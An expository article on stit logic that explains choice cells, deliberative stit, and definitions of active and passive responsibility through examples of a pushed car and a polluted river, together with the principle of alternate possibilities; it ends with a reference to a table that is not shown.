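# Responsibility in stit logic: active, passive, and the ability to do otherwise

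## How does stit logic describe an agent's choice?

Stit logic is a branch of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, that describes what agents bring about. The name abbreviates "seeing to it that", and a typical formula means that a certain agent sees to it that a certain proposition is true. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the operator in a 1988 paper and set out the mature theory with Ming Xu in *Facing the Future* (2001). John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, published the same year, gave the now-standard extensions to groups and strategies and connected the theory to obligation.

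Stit logic is useful for questions like the one Streit poses in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*: something happened, so who did it? For example, a car has rolled down a hill into a wall, and two people were standing behind it. We would like a rule that identifies who was responsible from a description of what each person could do and what each did.

"Responsible" has several senses, and such a rule covers only some of them. A lifeguard has forward-looking responsibility for the swimmers on her beach this afternoon, which is a task or duty concerning things that have yet to happen. She may also have backward-looking responsibility for a drowning last week, and this is the sense at issue when someone asks who did it. Backward-looking responsibility need not amount to blame. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, defines causal responsibility as the kind that comes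 solely from having brought a state of affairs about, whatever the agent believed or intended. A toddler who releases a handbrake is causally responsible for the crash but not to blame for it, because blame also depends on factors such as what the agent knew and ought to have done.

Streit lists three conditions that philosophers traditionally place on responsibility: the agent's action played a role in the outcome, the agent acted freely enough, and the agent had a suitable alternative. Stit logic has tools for representing the first and third conditions. It can represent little about freedom beyond whether several options were open, and Streit sets the second condition aside.

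### Moments, histories and choice cells

Stit logic starts by modelling time as a tree of moments, ordered from earlier to later. The tree branches only towards the future, so each moment has one past but may have many possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree (formally, a maximal set of linearly ordered moments) and represents one complete possible course of events. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, recounts that Arthur Prior, the founder of tense logic, developed this picture in the 1960s from a suggestion by Saul Kripke. Belnap rejected its usual label, "branching time", on the ground that histories branch rather than time itself.

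Since many histories can pass through one moment, a sentence about the future usually has no truth value at a moment alone. At a given moment, "The car will crash" is true relative to the histories on which the car later crashes and false relative to the others. Stit logic therefore evaluates every formula at a pair *m*/*h*, where *m* is a moment and *h* is a history that passes through it.

Agents can rarely select a single future, but they can rule some futures out, and the model represents a choice as doing this. At each moment *m*, the histories still open are those that pass through *m*, and the model divides them into choice cells for each agent. The cells form a partition, so every open history lies in exactly one cell and no cell is empty. To act is to confine the future to one cell. Canavotto gives the example of Alice, who has fifty-two cards face up in front of her and picks the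 ace of spades. She has fifty-two cells, one for each card. The cell for the ace still contains many histories, because her pick doesn't settle which card her opponent will take or whether a neighbour is about to ring the doorbell.

An agent may also have only one cell, which contains every open history. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) suspects that most people are in this situation most of the time, and certainly when asleep.

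One of the two conditions on the cells is **no choice between undivided histories**, which means that no choice at *m* can separate two histories that pass through *m* and share a later moment. In another of Canavotto's cases, Giulia is driving from Bergamo to Milan and can leave the motorway at the first, second or third exit. At the first exit she has two cells, one for turning off and one for driving on. The histories in which she takes the second or third exit both lie in the cell for driving on, because they haven't divided yet. She can't choose between them until she reaches the second exit.

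The other condition is **independence of agents**, which requires that for any combination of cells, one for each agent, at least one history lies in all of them. So any choice open to one agent is compatible with any simultaneous choice open to another. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, illustrate this with a picture from John von Neumann's game theory, in which one agent picks a row of a grid and the other picks a column. If there are three rows and four columns, independence means that each of the twelve squares contains at least one history.

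### The operators

With the cells in place, the truth conditions are short. Each formula below is evaluated at *m*/*h*.

- □φ is true when φ is true on every history open at *m*. Logicians then call φ settled, or historically necessary. Its partner ◇φ is true when φ is true on at least one open history.
- [a]φ is true when φ is true on every history in the cell of agent a that contains *h*. Agent a's present choice guarantees φ, whatever else happens.
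- [G]φ is the same for a group G. The group's cell is the intersection of its members' cells: the histories that are compatible with what every one of them is doing.
- ⟨G⟩φ is true when φ is true on at least one history in the group's cell. Hold the actual choices of G fixed, and φ is still possible. It is shorthand for ¬[G]¬φ, just as ◇φ is shorthand for ¬□¬φ.

The history *h* determines which of the available cells each agent actually chose. Canavotto points out that other well-known logics of interacting agents, such as coalition logic, describe what agents can do but don't adequately describe what they in fact do. Judging responsibility requires knowing both. Stit logic expresses ability by combining the two kinds of operator, so ◇[a]φ means that some choice open to *a* would guarantee φ. This is a demanding notion of ability, because a choice that would lead to φ only with luck doesn't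 count.

The condition [a]φ is much too weak to mean "a is responsible for φ". If φ is true on every open history, it is true on every history in a's cell as well, so □φ implies [a]φ for every agent a. Every agent therefore counts as seeing to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The same problem arises with facts about the past, which are also settled. Suppose the owner of the parked car left it in neutral an hour ago. He did so on every history that is still open, so Alice, who has just arrived, counts as seeing to it that he left the car in neutral, as does every other agent, even someone asleep across the road.

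The remedy is **deliberative stit**, which adds a second requirement:

[a]φ ∧ ¬□φ

In deliberative stit, an agent a sees to it that φ when a's choice guarantees φ (the positive condition) and φ was not already settled (the negative condition). Franz von Kutschera proposed such an operator in 1986, Horty arrived at it independently, and *The deliberative stit* (Horty and Belnap 1995) developed it at length. The name alludes to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about what could be otherwise. The 1988 operator, now known as achievement stit, is more complicated and applies when an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed a present fact. Deliberative stit concerns the choice while the agent is making it. Müller thinks its simpler logic is one likely reason it has become the more common of the two.

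Two features of the negative condition matter for responsibility. First, it ensures that the agent had a choice that bore on φ. If a's actual cell contains only φ-histories and φ fails on some history, that history must be in another of a's cells, so an agent with only one cell never deliberatively sees to anything. Second, the condition requires only that another choice would have allowed φ to fail, not that a could have guaranteed ¬φ.

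Second, under deliberative stit, an agent who sees to something does not necessarily see to its logical consequences. Belnap gave an example for achievement stit that works equally well here. A person sees to it that an injured man is bandaged, which implies that there is an injured man. But the helper did not see to it that there is an injured man, since that was settled before the helper arrived. Bare [a]φ wrongly implies that the helper did, which would be a bad mistake in a theory of responsibility.

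Logicians still tend to take [a]φ as the basic operator because it obeys the laws of the modal logic S5, which makes it technically more convenient. Given □, [a]φ and the deliberative operator can each be defined from the other, since [a]φ is equivalent to "a deliberatively sees to it that φ, or φ is settled".

### Two people and a parked car

Streit uses a small case that shows all of this at work. A car stands on a hill in neutral. Alice and Bob can each push it or not. Neither is strong enough to move it alone, but if both push, it rolls downhill and crashes into a wall. Only one moment matters, so the rest of the tree can drop out of sight, and four histories are enough:

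- *h*₁: both push, and the car crashes.
- *h*₂: only Alice pushes, and the car stays put.
- *h*₃: only Bob pushes, and the car stays put.
- *h*₄: neither pushes, and the car stays put.

Alice's cells are {*h*₁, *h*₂}, where she pushes, and {*h*₃, *h*₄}, where she doesn't. Bob's are {*h*₁, *h*₃} and {*h*₂, *h*₄}. Each of Alice's cells shares exactly one history with each of Bob's, so independence holds. "Crash" stands for the proposition that the car will crash.

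| Formula | *h*₁ (both push) | *h*₂ (only Alice) | *h*₃ (only Bob) | *h*₄ (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crash | true | false | false | false |
| □crash | false | false | false | false |
| [Alice]crash | false | false | false | false |
| [Bob]crash | false | false | false | false |
| [{Alice, Bob}]crash | true | false | false | false |
| [Alice]¬crash | false | false | true | true |
| [Bob]¬crash | false | true | false | true |
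| ⟨Alice⟩crash | true | true | false | false |
| ⟨Bob⟩crash | true | false | true | false |
| ◇[Alice]¬crash | true | true | true | true |
| ◇[Bob]¬crash | true | true | true | true |

Suppose that *h*₁ is what happens. Alice's cell is then {*h*₁, *h*₂}. The car doesn't crash on *h*₂, so [Alice]crash is false. Her push didn't guarantee the crash, because the car would have stayed where it was if Bob hadn't pushed. The same reasoning with *h*₃ makes [Bob]crash false. The pair's cell is the intersection of {*h*₁, *h*₂} and {*h*₁, *h*₃}, which is {*h*₁}. The car crashes on *h*₁, so [{Alice, Bob}]crash is true. The crash also wasn't settled, since the car doesn't crash on three of the open histories. So the pair deliberatively sees to it that the car crashes, but neither member does.

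That verdict is right as far as it goes, since Alice and Bob brought about the crash together. But many people would also want to say something about each of them individually, and the table gives us a basis for doing so. On *h*₁ the formula ◇[Alice]¬crash is true, because Alice could have chosen not to push, which would have kept the car in place whatever Bob did. Bob had such a choice too. The distinction between active and passive responsibility starts from the difference between what an agent's choice made unavoidable and what the agent could have prevented.

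The other columns show that standing still counts as a choice. On *h*₂ Alice pushes, but Bob, by not pushing, sees to it that the car doesn't crash. On *h*₄ each of them separately sees to it that the car doesn't crash, and either one's choice would have been enough.

### Larger groups

Group choice needs its own operator because a group can guarantee things that no member guarantees, as the row for the pair shows. Otherwise, a group behaves much like one agent with a finer partition. Belnap and Perloff observe that any result about a single agent also holds for groups, provided that its proof doesn't use independence. This condition is needed because two different groups can share a member, and then their choices are not independent.

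Every extra member makes the group's cell smaller or leaves it as it was, since intersecting with one more set can never add a history. So if φ is true throughout the cell of G, it is true throughout the cell of any larger group H:

[G]φ → [H]φ, whenever G ⊆ H

The negative condition ¬□φ does not depend on the group, so the principle also holds for deliberative stit. The smallest group is the empty group, which holds nobody's choice fixed. Sergot (2021) notes in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* that [∅]φ is just □φ. The largest group is Ag, the set of all agents in the model, which has the finest cells.

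This makes it awkward to assign responsibility, because a group can see to something that one of its members had nothing to do with. Suppose a third person, Carol, is on a bench near the car and can either read her book or look at the view, which makes eight histories. On any history where Alice and Bob both push, the group of Alice, Bob and Carol sees to it that the car crashes, although Carol played no part. Belnap and Perloff make the same point with characters from *The Three Musketeers*. If Athos, Porthos and Aramis together raise nine or ten pistoles, then the group of four that includes d'Artagnan has also seen to it, even if he contributed nothing. Belnap and Perloff respond with a stricter operator, which is true of a group only when no smaller group within it would have been enough. In the car example, it is true of Alice and Bob but not of the group that includes Carol.

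A group in this sense is any set of agents, even if they do not know one another or share a plan. Streit calls the treatment somewhat crude and declines to conclude from it that responsibility proper can attach to groups. That caution seems right, because [G]φ means only that the agents' choices together were enough for φ. It does not settle whether the agents form a collective that can be held to account.

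### What independence rules out

It follows from independence that if Alice and Bob are different agents, then [Alice][Bob]φ implies □φ. This means one agent can see to it that another sees to something only if that thing was already settled.

To prove this, suppose [Alice][Bob]φ is true on *h*, and let *h*′ be any open history. By independence, Alice's cell around *h* and Bob's cell around *h*′ share a history *k*. Since *k* lies in Alice's cell, [Bob]φ is true on *k*. Since *k* and *h*′ lie in the same cell of Bob's, φ is true on *h*′. Since *h*′ could be any open history, φ is settled.

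Ordinary speech is full of apparent counterexamples, such as "Queen Anne sees to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamond tags." Belnap and Perloff reply that her order does not guarantee this, because d'Artagnan could still disobey. Instead, she sees to it that he is obligated to retrieve them. In other cases, one agent forces a choice on another. The Cardinal sees to it that Monsieur Bonacieux either agrees to spy on his wife or goes back to his cell, and Bonacieux chooses which. This seems a fair description of orders and threats, but it means that tracing responsibility from a subordinate back to a commander requires modeling the order and the deed as separate choices at separate moments.

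Some cases challenge the independence condition. Porthos can use the friends' last few pistoles to repay a debt, and Athos can use them to buy meals, but they can't both succeed. Belnap and Perloff answer that the story is incoherent if the choices are simultaneous. If Porthos has the power to repay the debt whatever anyone else does, then Athos has no power to buy the meals, because his plan depends on Porthos holding back. Sergot is less convinced. He describes two agents, either of whom can move, though they can't both move at once. That leaves three histories instead of four, and the square of the grid where both move is empty. A defender of independence would presumably say that each agent can only choose to *try* to move, which restores the fourth square. Sergot thinks modellers often treat actions that really happen in sequence as simultaneous, and that independence is undesirable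 in such models. The car case satisfies the condition, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

### Choices without actions or intentions

In the formal model of the car, the cell {*h*₁, *h*₂} is only a set of histories, and "Alice pushes" is a label for the reader's convenience. *The Logic of Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) notes that stit theory usually has no category of actions. It represents what an agent does entirely by the outcomes that remain possible afterwards. A cell stands for one particular doing at one moment, so the basic model cannot express that Alice on Monday and Bob on Tuesday did the same kind of thing. Some later theories of causation add action types for this reason.

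This economy lets a modeller ask who guaranteed the crash without first deciding whether leaning on a bumper is one action or several, or whether standing idle is an action. Müller stresses that agents' beliefs also play no role in the basic theory, despite the word "deliberative" in the name of its best-known operator. The four histories and the two partitions are the same whether Alice wanted the wall demolished or thought she was helping the owner to park.

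## When is an agent actively responsible, and when passively?

Logicians call an agent **actively responsible** for an outcome if her choice made it unavoidable, and **passively responsible** if it happened and she could have prevented it. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) describes the contrast as one between making something happen and merely letting it happen. When Alice and Bob push the parked car together, neither one's push guarantees the crash, but either of them could have prevented it by standing still. On this rough account, both are passively but not actively responsible for the crash.

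The rough account leaves two points open. The first is which clause active responsibility should include to exclude outcomes that were going to happen anyway, and the literature offers two. The second is what "could have prevented" means, because what an agent can prevent may depend on what other people do. Authors settle these points differently, so they can disagree about who is responsible even when they all use the terms "active" and "passive responsibility".

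### Three pairs of definitions

The formula behind passive responsibility comes from work on regret. People who regret an outcome typically think that they could have prevented it, so Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2009), in *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions*, needed a way to express that thought in stit logic. They published a longer version in 2011. For an agent a and an outcome φ, the formula of Lorini and Schwarzentruber is

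φ ∧ ¬[Ag∖{a}]φ

where Ag∖{a} is everybody except a. It means that φ is true and that the choices of everybody else did not guarantee it. An equivalent way to write it is φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖{a}⟩¬φ: hold the others' actual choices fixed, and φ could still have been false. In the models that Lorini and Schwarzentruber use, the agents' choices together determine a single history, so the only thing left to vary is what a does.

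In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014) then studied how people assign responsibility to themselves and others, and how this leads to emotions such as guilt and pride. De Giacomo and colleagues, including Lorini, credit that work with the distinction between active and passive responsibility. They equate active responsibility with deliberative stit, [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ, and passive responsibility with the formula from the work on regret.

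Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, follows Lorini, Longin and Mayor in requiring that the agent had an alternative, but his requirement is stronger. The agent must have had a choice that would have guaranteed ¬φ (◇[a]¬φ). He includes this condition in both of his definitions, while Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, use it only for the passive kind, which they call counterfactual responsibility. Their definitions also include a condition on what the agents know, which makes no difference when everyone is fully informed.

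| | Active responsibility | Passive responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Lorini, Longin and Mayor | [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ | φ ∧ ¬[Ag∖{a}]φ |
| Ramírez Abarca | [a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ |
| Naumov and Tao | [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ | φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ |

In rock-paper-scissors, one formula for passive responsibility can hold while the other fails. A player who shows rock against paper could have won with scissors, so by Lorini and Schwarzentruber's formula she is passively responsible for not winning. But no sign was certain to win, so Naumov and Tao's condition, ◇[a]¬φ, is false when φ is "she does not win". Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) observe in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* that Naumov and Tao's condition is stronger. A choice that excludes φ whatever the others do also excludes it given what they actually did. From here on, passive responsibility means φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ.

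The formulas for active responsibility share the positive condition [a]φ and differ in the negative one. The **weak alternative condition**, ¬□φ, requires only that φ was not settled. The **strong alternative condition**, ◇[a]¬φ, also requires that the agent could have ruled φ out.

### Refraining

The definition of passive responsibility contains no clause to the effect that the agent failed to prevent φ, and it doesn't need one. Suppose a's choice had guaranteed ¬φ. Then ¬φ would be true on every history in a's cell. The actual history is one of these, so φ would not have happened. The following formula is therefore valid:

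φ → ¬[a]¬φ

If something happened, nobody prevented it. The conjunct φ therefore expresses both the outcome and the agent's failure to prevent it, so Ramírez Abarca reads the whole definition to mean that the agent could have prevented φ but refrained.

Refraining in this sense doesn't imply that the agent considered stepping in, or even noticed that she could. A definition of *knowingly* letting something happen needs a separate clause, because φ can be true without the agent's knowing that she isn't preventing it.

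In the formulas, whether an agent is actively or passively responsible depends on how the agent's cell relates to the outcome, not on whether the agent did something or nothing. Ramírez Abarca encourages the second reading by associating active responsibility with contributions and passive responsibility with omissions. But an agent can be actively responsible through an omission. Naumov and Tao discuss a salsa team that can compete only if one particular dancer turns up along with at least one of her three partners. Nobody comes. By staying at home, the indispensable dancer guarantees that the team can't compete, and it might have competed if she had come, so she is actively responsible under the weak condition. Alice, on the other hand, pushes the car as hard as she can and is only passively responsible for the crash.

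### What follows from what

With the strong condition, active responsibility implies passive responsibility. Both require ◇[a]¬φ; active responsibility also requires [a]φ, and passive responsibility requires φ. The actual history lies in a's own cell, so [a]φ implies φ.

The strong condition also implies the weak one. If some choice open to a would have guaranteed ¬φ, then ¬φ is true on at least one open history, so φ was not settled.

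Putting these together gives a simple equivalence. An agent is actively responsible in the strong sense exactly when she is actively responsible in the weak sense and also passively responsible:

([a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ) ↔ ([a]φ ∧ ¬□φ) ∧ (φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ)

The strong definition picks out the cases where the agent both made the outcome happen and could have prevented it. Someone who adopts the weak definition and also keeps passive responsibility can still identify all of these cases, so the strong definition doesn't introduce a further way of being responsible.

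The weak version of active responsibility doesn't entail passive responsibility, or vice versa. The car example shows that an agent can be passively responsible without being actively responsible. The salsa team example shows the converse. By staying away, the indispensable dancer guaranteed that the team couldn't compete, but she couldn't have guaranteed that it could, because a partner also had to turn up.

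Independence also implies that if a's choice guarantees φ, no other agent b could have guaranteed ¬φ. Otherwise a's actual cell would contain only φ-histories and some cell of b's would contain only ¬φ-histories. By independence, those two cells share a history, and φ would be both true and false on it.

So if one agent is actively responsible for an outcome, in either sense, nobody else can be passively responsible for it. Two agents therefore can't both be actively responsible in the strong sense, because each would also have to be passively responsible, which the other's active responsibility rules out. In the weak sense, any number of agents can be actively responsible for the same outcome.

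### The polluted river

Naumov and Tao use an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that distinguishes all these definitions. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Who is responsible depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish, and Halpern considers three thresholds: 120, 80 and 50 kilograms.

Each company either dumps its load or doesn't, so there are four histories, just as there were for the car. What changes with the threshold is the set of histories on which the fish die:

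- At 120 kilograms, the fish die only if both companies dump.
- At 80 kilograms, they die whenever A dumps. B's 60 kilograms are not enough without A's load, and A's 100 are enough without B's.
- At 50 kilograms, they die if either company dumps.

In every case, both companies actually dump.

| Definition | 120 kg | 80 kg | 50 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, weak condition: [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ | nobody | A | A and B |
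| Active, strong condition: [a]φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | nobody | A | nobody |
| Passive: φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ | A and B | A | nobody |

The 120-kilogram river example has the same structure as the parked car example, so here too both companies are passively responsible and neither is actively responsible.

At 80 kilograms the three definitions agree. A's dumping is enough to kill the fish, and A could have guaranteed their survival by not dumping. B could neither kill the fish alone nor guarantee their survival. Its load makes no difference to whether they die, and B is not responsible under any of the definitions.

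The definitions give different results at 50 kilograms. Each company's load is enough to kill the fish, and their death wasn't settled, because they would have lived if neither company had dumped. Both companies are therefore actively responsible under the weak condition. But neither could have guaranteed that the fish survived, because the other could have killed them on its own. So ◇[a]¬φ is false for both A and B, and nobody is responsible under the strong condition or the passive definition. The indispensable dancer is likewise actively responsible in the weak sense but not passively responsible.

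The bottom row would be the same under the formula that holds the others' choices fixed. For instance, given that B dumped, A could have saved the fish at 120 and 80 kilograms but not at 50.

### What each definition costs

The last two columns show an awkward consequence of the strong condition. Company A does the same thing at 80 kilograms as at 50, but at 50 the fish are easier to kill, so dumping is even more dangerous. Yet the condition clears A of responsibility, because B can now kill the fish too. A company could therefore avoid responsibility by choosing a river where another polluter is also able to kill the fish.

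The same structure arises with a firing squad. If several shooters fire at a prisoner simultaneously and any one shot would be lethal, no shooter could have guaranteed that the prisoner lived. Naumov and Tao conclude that no shooter has counterfactual responsibility for the death, but that everyone who fires is responsible for seeing to it. The second conclusion no longer holds if we adopt the strong condition. Most people would find it strange to call a lone executioner actively responsible for a death but not any member of a squad of eight.

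Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that the strong condition leads to a policy he calls "leniency on blameworthy agents". He adopts it mainly because it makes active responsibility always imply passive responsibility, which greatly simplifies the relation between the two. The implication still holds when he adds knowledge and intention to the definitions. The strong condition also fits the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt formulated this principle in order to criticise it.

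The simplification seems a weak reason by itself, because a logician can get the same tidy category by taking the weak definition and passive responsibility together, without denying that the companies or the shooters are actively responsible. The strong condition is lenient about blame, and for the same reason it withholds credit for some good outcomes. Suppose two donors each pay the full cost of an operation when one payment would have been enough. Neither could have guaranteed that the operation went unfunded, so under the strong condition neither is actively responsible for funding it.

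The weak condition also has a drawback, because the alternative it requires can be very remote. Suppose ten companies each dump enough to kill the fish. If one of them had held back, the other nine could still have chosen in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the fish would have survived only if all nine had held back as well. That single history makes ¬□φ true, so each of the ten is actively responsible. The formula does not allow for degrees, so each company is responsible in the same way as a company with sole control over the river. A defender of the weak condition can answer that ¬□φ was meant only to exclude settled facts, and that measuring an agent's influence is a separate task. That answer seems right, but then we learn little about how much an agent could have changed from knowing that it is actively responsible in the weak sense.

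The positive condition shared by both versions of active responsibility causes a further problem. In the 80-kilogram river, A was responsible by every definition. A variant adds a water authority that can save the fish, whatever the companies do, by flushing the river at the moment they dump. The authority doesn't flush, and the fish die. A's dumping no longer guarantees their death, because they survive on the histories where the authority flushes, so A is not actively responsible in either sense. A is still passively responsible, since the fish would have lived if it hadn't dumped, but the authority is now passively responsible too, so the definitions put the polluter and the failed rescuer in the same category.

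The earlier result about independence implies that nobody can be actively responsible for an outcome that somebody else had the power to prevent. This restriction is easy to overlook in a model with two agents, but in most real cases some inspector, supervisor or passer-by could have stepped in, so active responsibility for the harm will be rare. Most judgments of responsibility must then rely on passive responsibility, which does not distinguish among the people who could have stopped the harm.

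### Can one kind be defined from the other?

Neither the weak version of active responsibility nor passive responsibility implies the other. Naumov and Tao nevertheless proved that passive responsibility can be expressed with the operator for active responsibility, but not the other way around.

Their construction draws on the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that people forbear from doing something when they can do it but in fact don't. Belnap and Perloff preferred the word "refraining", and Horty and Belnap later observed that deliberative stit captures the idea if one applies it twice. Write Dφ for "a deliberatively sees to it that φ", that is, for [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ. Then D¬Dψ is true exactly when a does not see to ψ but could have. To prevent φ is to see to ¬φ, so Naumov and Tao put ¬φ in the place of ψ and obtain

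(φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ) ↔ (φ ∧ D¬D¬φ)

The proof is short when everyone is fully informed. From left to right, suppose that φ is true and that a had another cell on which φ is false throughout. On that other cell, D¬φ is true, because the choice guarantees ¬φ, and ¬φ was not settled, since φ actually happened. On a's actual cell, D¬φ is false throughout, because this cell contains the actual history, where φ is true. So a's actual choice guarantees ¬D¬φ, which was not settled, and D¬D¬φ is therefore true.

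From right to left, D¬D¬φ implies that ¬D¬φ was not settled, so D¬φ is true on some open history. On that history, a's choice guarantees ¬φ. So ◇[a]¬φ is true, and φ is true by assumption.

An agent is passively responsible for an outcome when the outcome occurs and the agent is actively responsible for not preventing it. At 120 kilograms, company A doesn't see to it that the fish die, but it does see to it that it fails to guarantee their survival, because it could only have guaranteed this by not dumping.

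Naumov and Tao show that the converse fails by comparing two games, each with one player and three actions. We can picture the games as two machines, each with a red, a green and a blue button. On both machines, the red button always rings a bell, and the green button may or may not ring it. The blue button always rings the bell on the *reliable* machine, but may or may not ring it on the *unreliable* one. Somebody presses blue, and the bell rings. On the reliable machine, she is actively responsible for the ringing, because blue guarantees it and green does not. On the unreliable machine she isn't, because the bell might not have rung when she pressed blue.

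Passive responsibility is the same on both machines. No button guarantees silence, so nobody is ever passively responsible for the bell's ringing. The red button guarantees ringing, so whenever the bell stays silent, the player is passively responsible for the silence. Ringing and silence are also both unsettled on either machine. So any formula about the bell that uses only passive responsibility, □ and the ordinary connectives is equivalent to "the bell rings", "the bell doesn't ring", something trivially true or something trivially false. The equivalence is the same on both machines, so no such formula can distinguish the machine on which the player is actively responsible from the other one.

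The reason is that whether φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ is true depends on what happened and on which choices a had, but not on which one a made. Adding the strong version of active responsibility doesn't help, because it requires a choice that guarantees the opposite outcome. No button guarantees silence, so nobody is actively responsible in the strong sense for either ringing or silence on either machine. We can therefore recover both of Ramírez Abarca's definitions from the weak one, but we can't recover the weak one from his two. That is a good reason to take the weak version as basic, even for someone who thinks that only the strong version justifies blame.

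Naumov and Tao's result applies to games in which all players choose once, at the same time. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, found that neither form of responsibility is definable from the other in games where players take turns.

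## Must a responsible agent have been able to do otherwise?

The weak and strong alternative conditions both rest on the assumption that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if they had some alternative. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this general assumption the **principle of alternate possibilities**. In his wording, a person is morally responsible for an action "only if he could have done otherwise". He said that practically no one seemed inclined to deny the principle, but argued that it is false.

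People appeal to the principle of alternative possibilities when they offer excuses such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it", both examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). Logicians also have a technical reason to adopt it. In 1969 Brian Chellas proposed an early logic of agency in which every agent sees to whatever is historically necessary. In *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (1992), he found it hard to believe that agents are accountable for what had to be the case anyway. The clause ¬□φ removes that result, but it also builds a weak form of the principle into the logic.

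### "Could" and "might"

Whether a responsible agent must have been able to do otherwise depends on what "could have done otherwise" means. *The way of the agent* (Belnap and Perloff 1992) uses stit logic to examine the conditional "if an agent did something, then the agent could have done otherwise". Belnap and Perloff found that its truth depends on what "otherwise" refers to, on the difference between "could" and "might", and on whether any agent can make infinitely many choices in a finite time. *Facing the future* (Belnap, Perloff and Xu 2001) has a chapter on the same question, with separate sections on whether the agent could have prevented the result, could have refrained, might have refrained, or had a strategy for not doing it.

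"Might have" concerns only whether something was possible, while "could have", when it follows an agent's name, concerns what the agent had the power to do. Belnap therefore holds that "could have" must take an agentive sentence, one that describes the agent as doing something. If a father saw to it that his children were educated, it follows that they might not have been educated. It is a further question whether he could have seen to it that he did not see to their education.

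For a single choice, deliberative stit gives definite answers. As before, write Dφ for [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ, and suppose that Dφ is true.

- **φ might have failed** (◇¬φ). This always follows, because it is just the negative condition.
- **The agent could have refrained** (◇D¬Dφ). This always follows too. Since φ might have failed, it is false on some open history *h*′. The agent's cell around *h*′ then contains a history without φ, so Dφ is false throughout that cell, and choosing it guarantees ¬Dφ. This was not settled, because the agent actually did see to φ. So D¬Dφ is true on *h*′.
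- **The agent could have seen to ¬φ** (◇[a]¬φ). This does not follow. The polluted river with the 50-kilogram threshold is a counterexample.

An agent who deliberatively sees to something could always have done otherwise in the sense of refraining, but not always in the sense of preventing the outcome. The strong condition requires the ability to prevent the outcome, which the logic of choice alone does not guarantee.

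On all these readings, the alternatives lie in an open future. Many compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, understand "could have done otherwise" differently. On the classical compatibilist view, which *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* traces back to David Hume, it means that the agent would have done otherwise under some condition, such as having wanted to. That can be true even if only one future is possible. In a stit model with only one history, every truth is settled and nobody deliberatively sees to anything, so the stit version of the principle matches the incompatibilist view.

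### Choices spread over time

Belnap and Perloff's original operator, achievement stit, concerns a present fact and an earlier choice that guaranteed it. To compare the present with what might have been happening now instead, Belnap groups moments into **instants**. If it is noon, the noon instant contains the actual moment and the noon moments on all the other histories. An agent a sees to it that φ at a moment *m* if there is an earlier moment *w*, called the witness, that meets two conditions:

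- *Positive condition:* φ is true at every moment in the same instant as *m* that a's choice at *w* left possible.
- *Negative condition:* some moment in that instant was still possible at *w*, and φ is not settled true there.

With this operator, even refraining becomes harder to guarantee. Belnap shows this with an abstract tree, which the following story illustrates. At nine o'clock Alice can bolt a gate shut or walk away. If she walks away, she may or may not happen to pass the gate again at eleven. If she does, she can bolt it then or leave it alone. If she leaves it alone or doesn't pass again, the wind may or may not blow it shut.

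Alice bolts the gate at nine. At noon, she has seen to it that the gate is shut, and her choice at nine is the witness. She couldn't have seen to it that the gate was open, because walking away would only have made that possible. Refraining means seeing to it that she doesn't see to it that the gate is shut. She couldn't have guaranteed at nine that she would refrain, either, because after walking away she might have come back and bolted the gate. But she *might* have refrained, since she could have passed the gate again at eleven and left it alone.

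Alice also had a strategy for not doing it. She could walk away at nine and leave the gate alone if she came back. An agent always has such a strategy, because as long as φ is not settled, at least one available choice does not guarantee φ. If she always makes a choice of that kind, she never guarantees φ. Belnap points out that the strategy helps only if the agent knows about it, wants to follow it and has the willpower to do so. He doubts that most experts on free will have had anything so conditional in mind.

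The claim that Alice might have refrained depends on how many choices she can make. A **busy chooser** makes infinitely many real choices in a finite period. Belnap's example is a runner who finishes a mile in ten minutes and could have dropped out at any of infinitely many moments before the finish, none of which was the last.

Busy choosers matter to the proof that an agent who saw to φ might have refrained. At the witness, she had another choice that did not guarantee φ. If that choice also ruled out her seeing to φ later, making it would have been refraining. If it didn't, she could still have seen to φ at some later moment, and the same reasoning applies there. If there are only finitely many choices to go through, we eventually reach one that counts as refraining.

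A busy chooser, who makes infinitely many choices in a finite time, may never make one that guarantees the outcome. Suppose Alice can bolt the gate at nine, at half past ten, at a quarter past eleven, and so on, with the time left until noon halving each time. A bolted gate stays shut, so the gate is open at noon only if she turns down every chance. No single refusal guarantees that she won't bolt it at the next opportunity, so no single choice can be the witness to her refraining, even on the history where she never bolts it.

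Belnap widens the definition so that a whole chain of choices can serve as the witness. His reason is that no single choice guarantees that the runner finishes in ten minutes either, yet the runner surely sees to it. On this definition, Alice does refrain in this example, through the whole series of refusals.

Belnap found a harder problem with refraining from refraining. If there are no busy choosers, an agent who refrains from refraining from something must do it. Belnap gives a counterexample with busy choosers, but admits that he doesn't understand it in intuitive terms.

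The table gives the results for an agent who saw to φ, using the simpler definition of achievement stit with a single witness.

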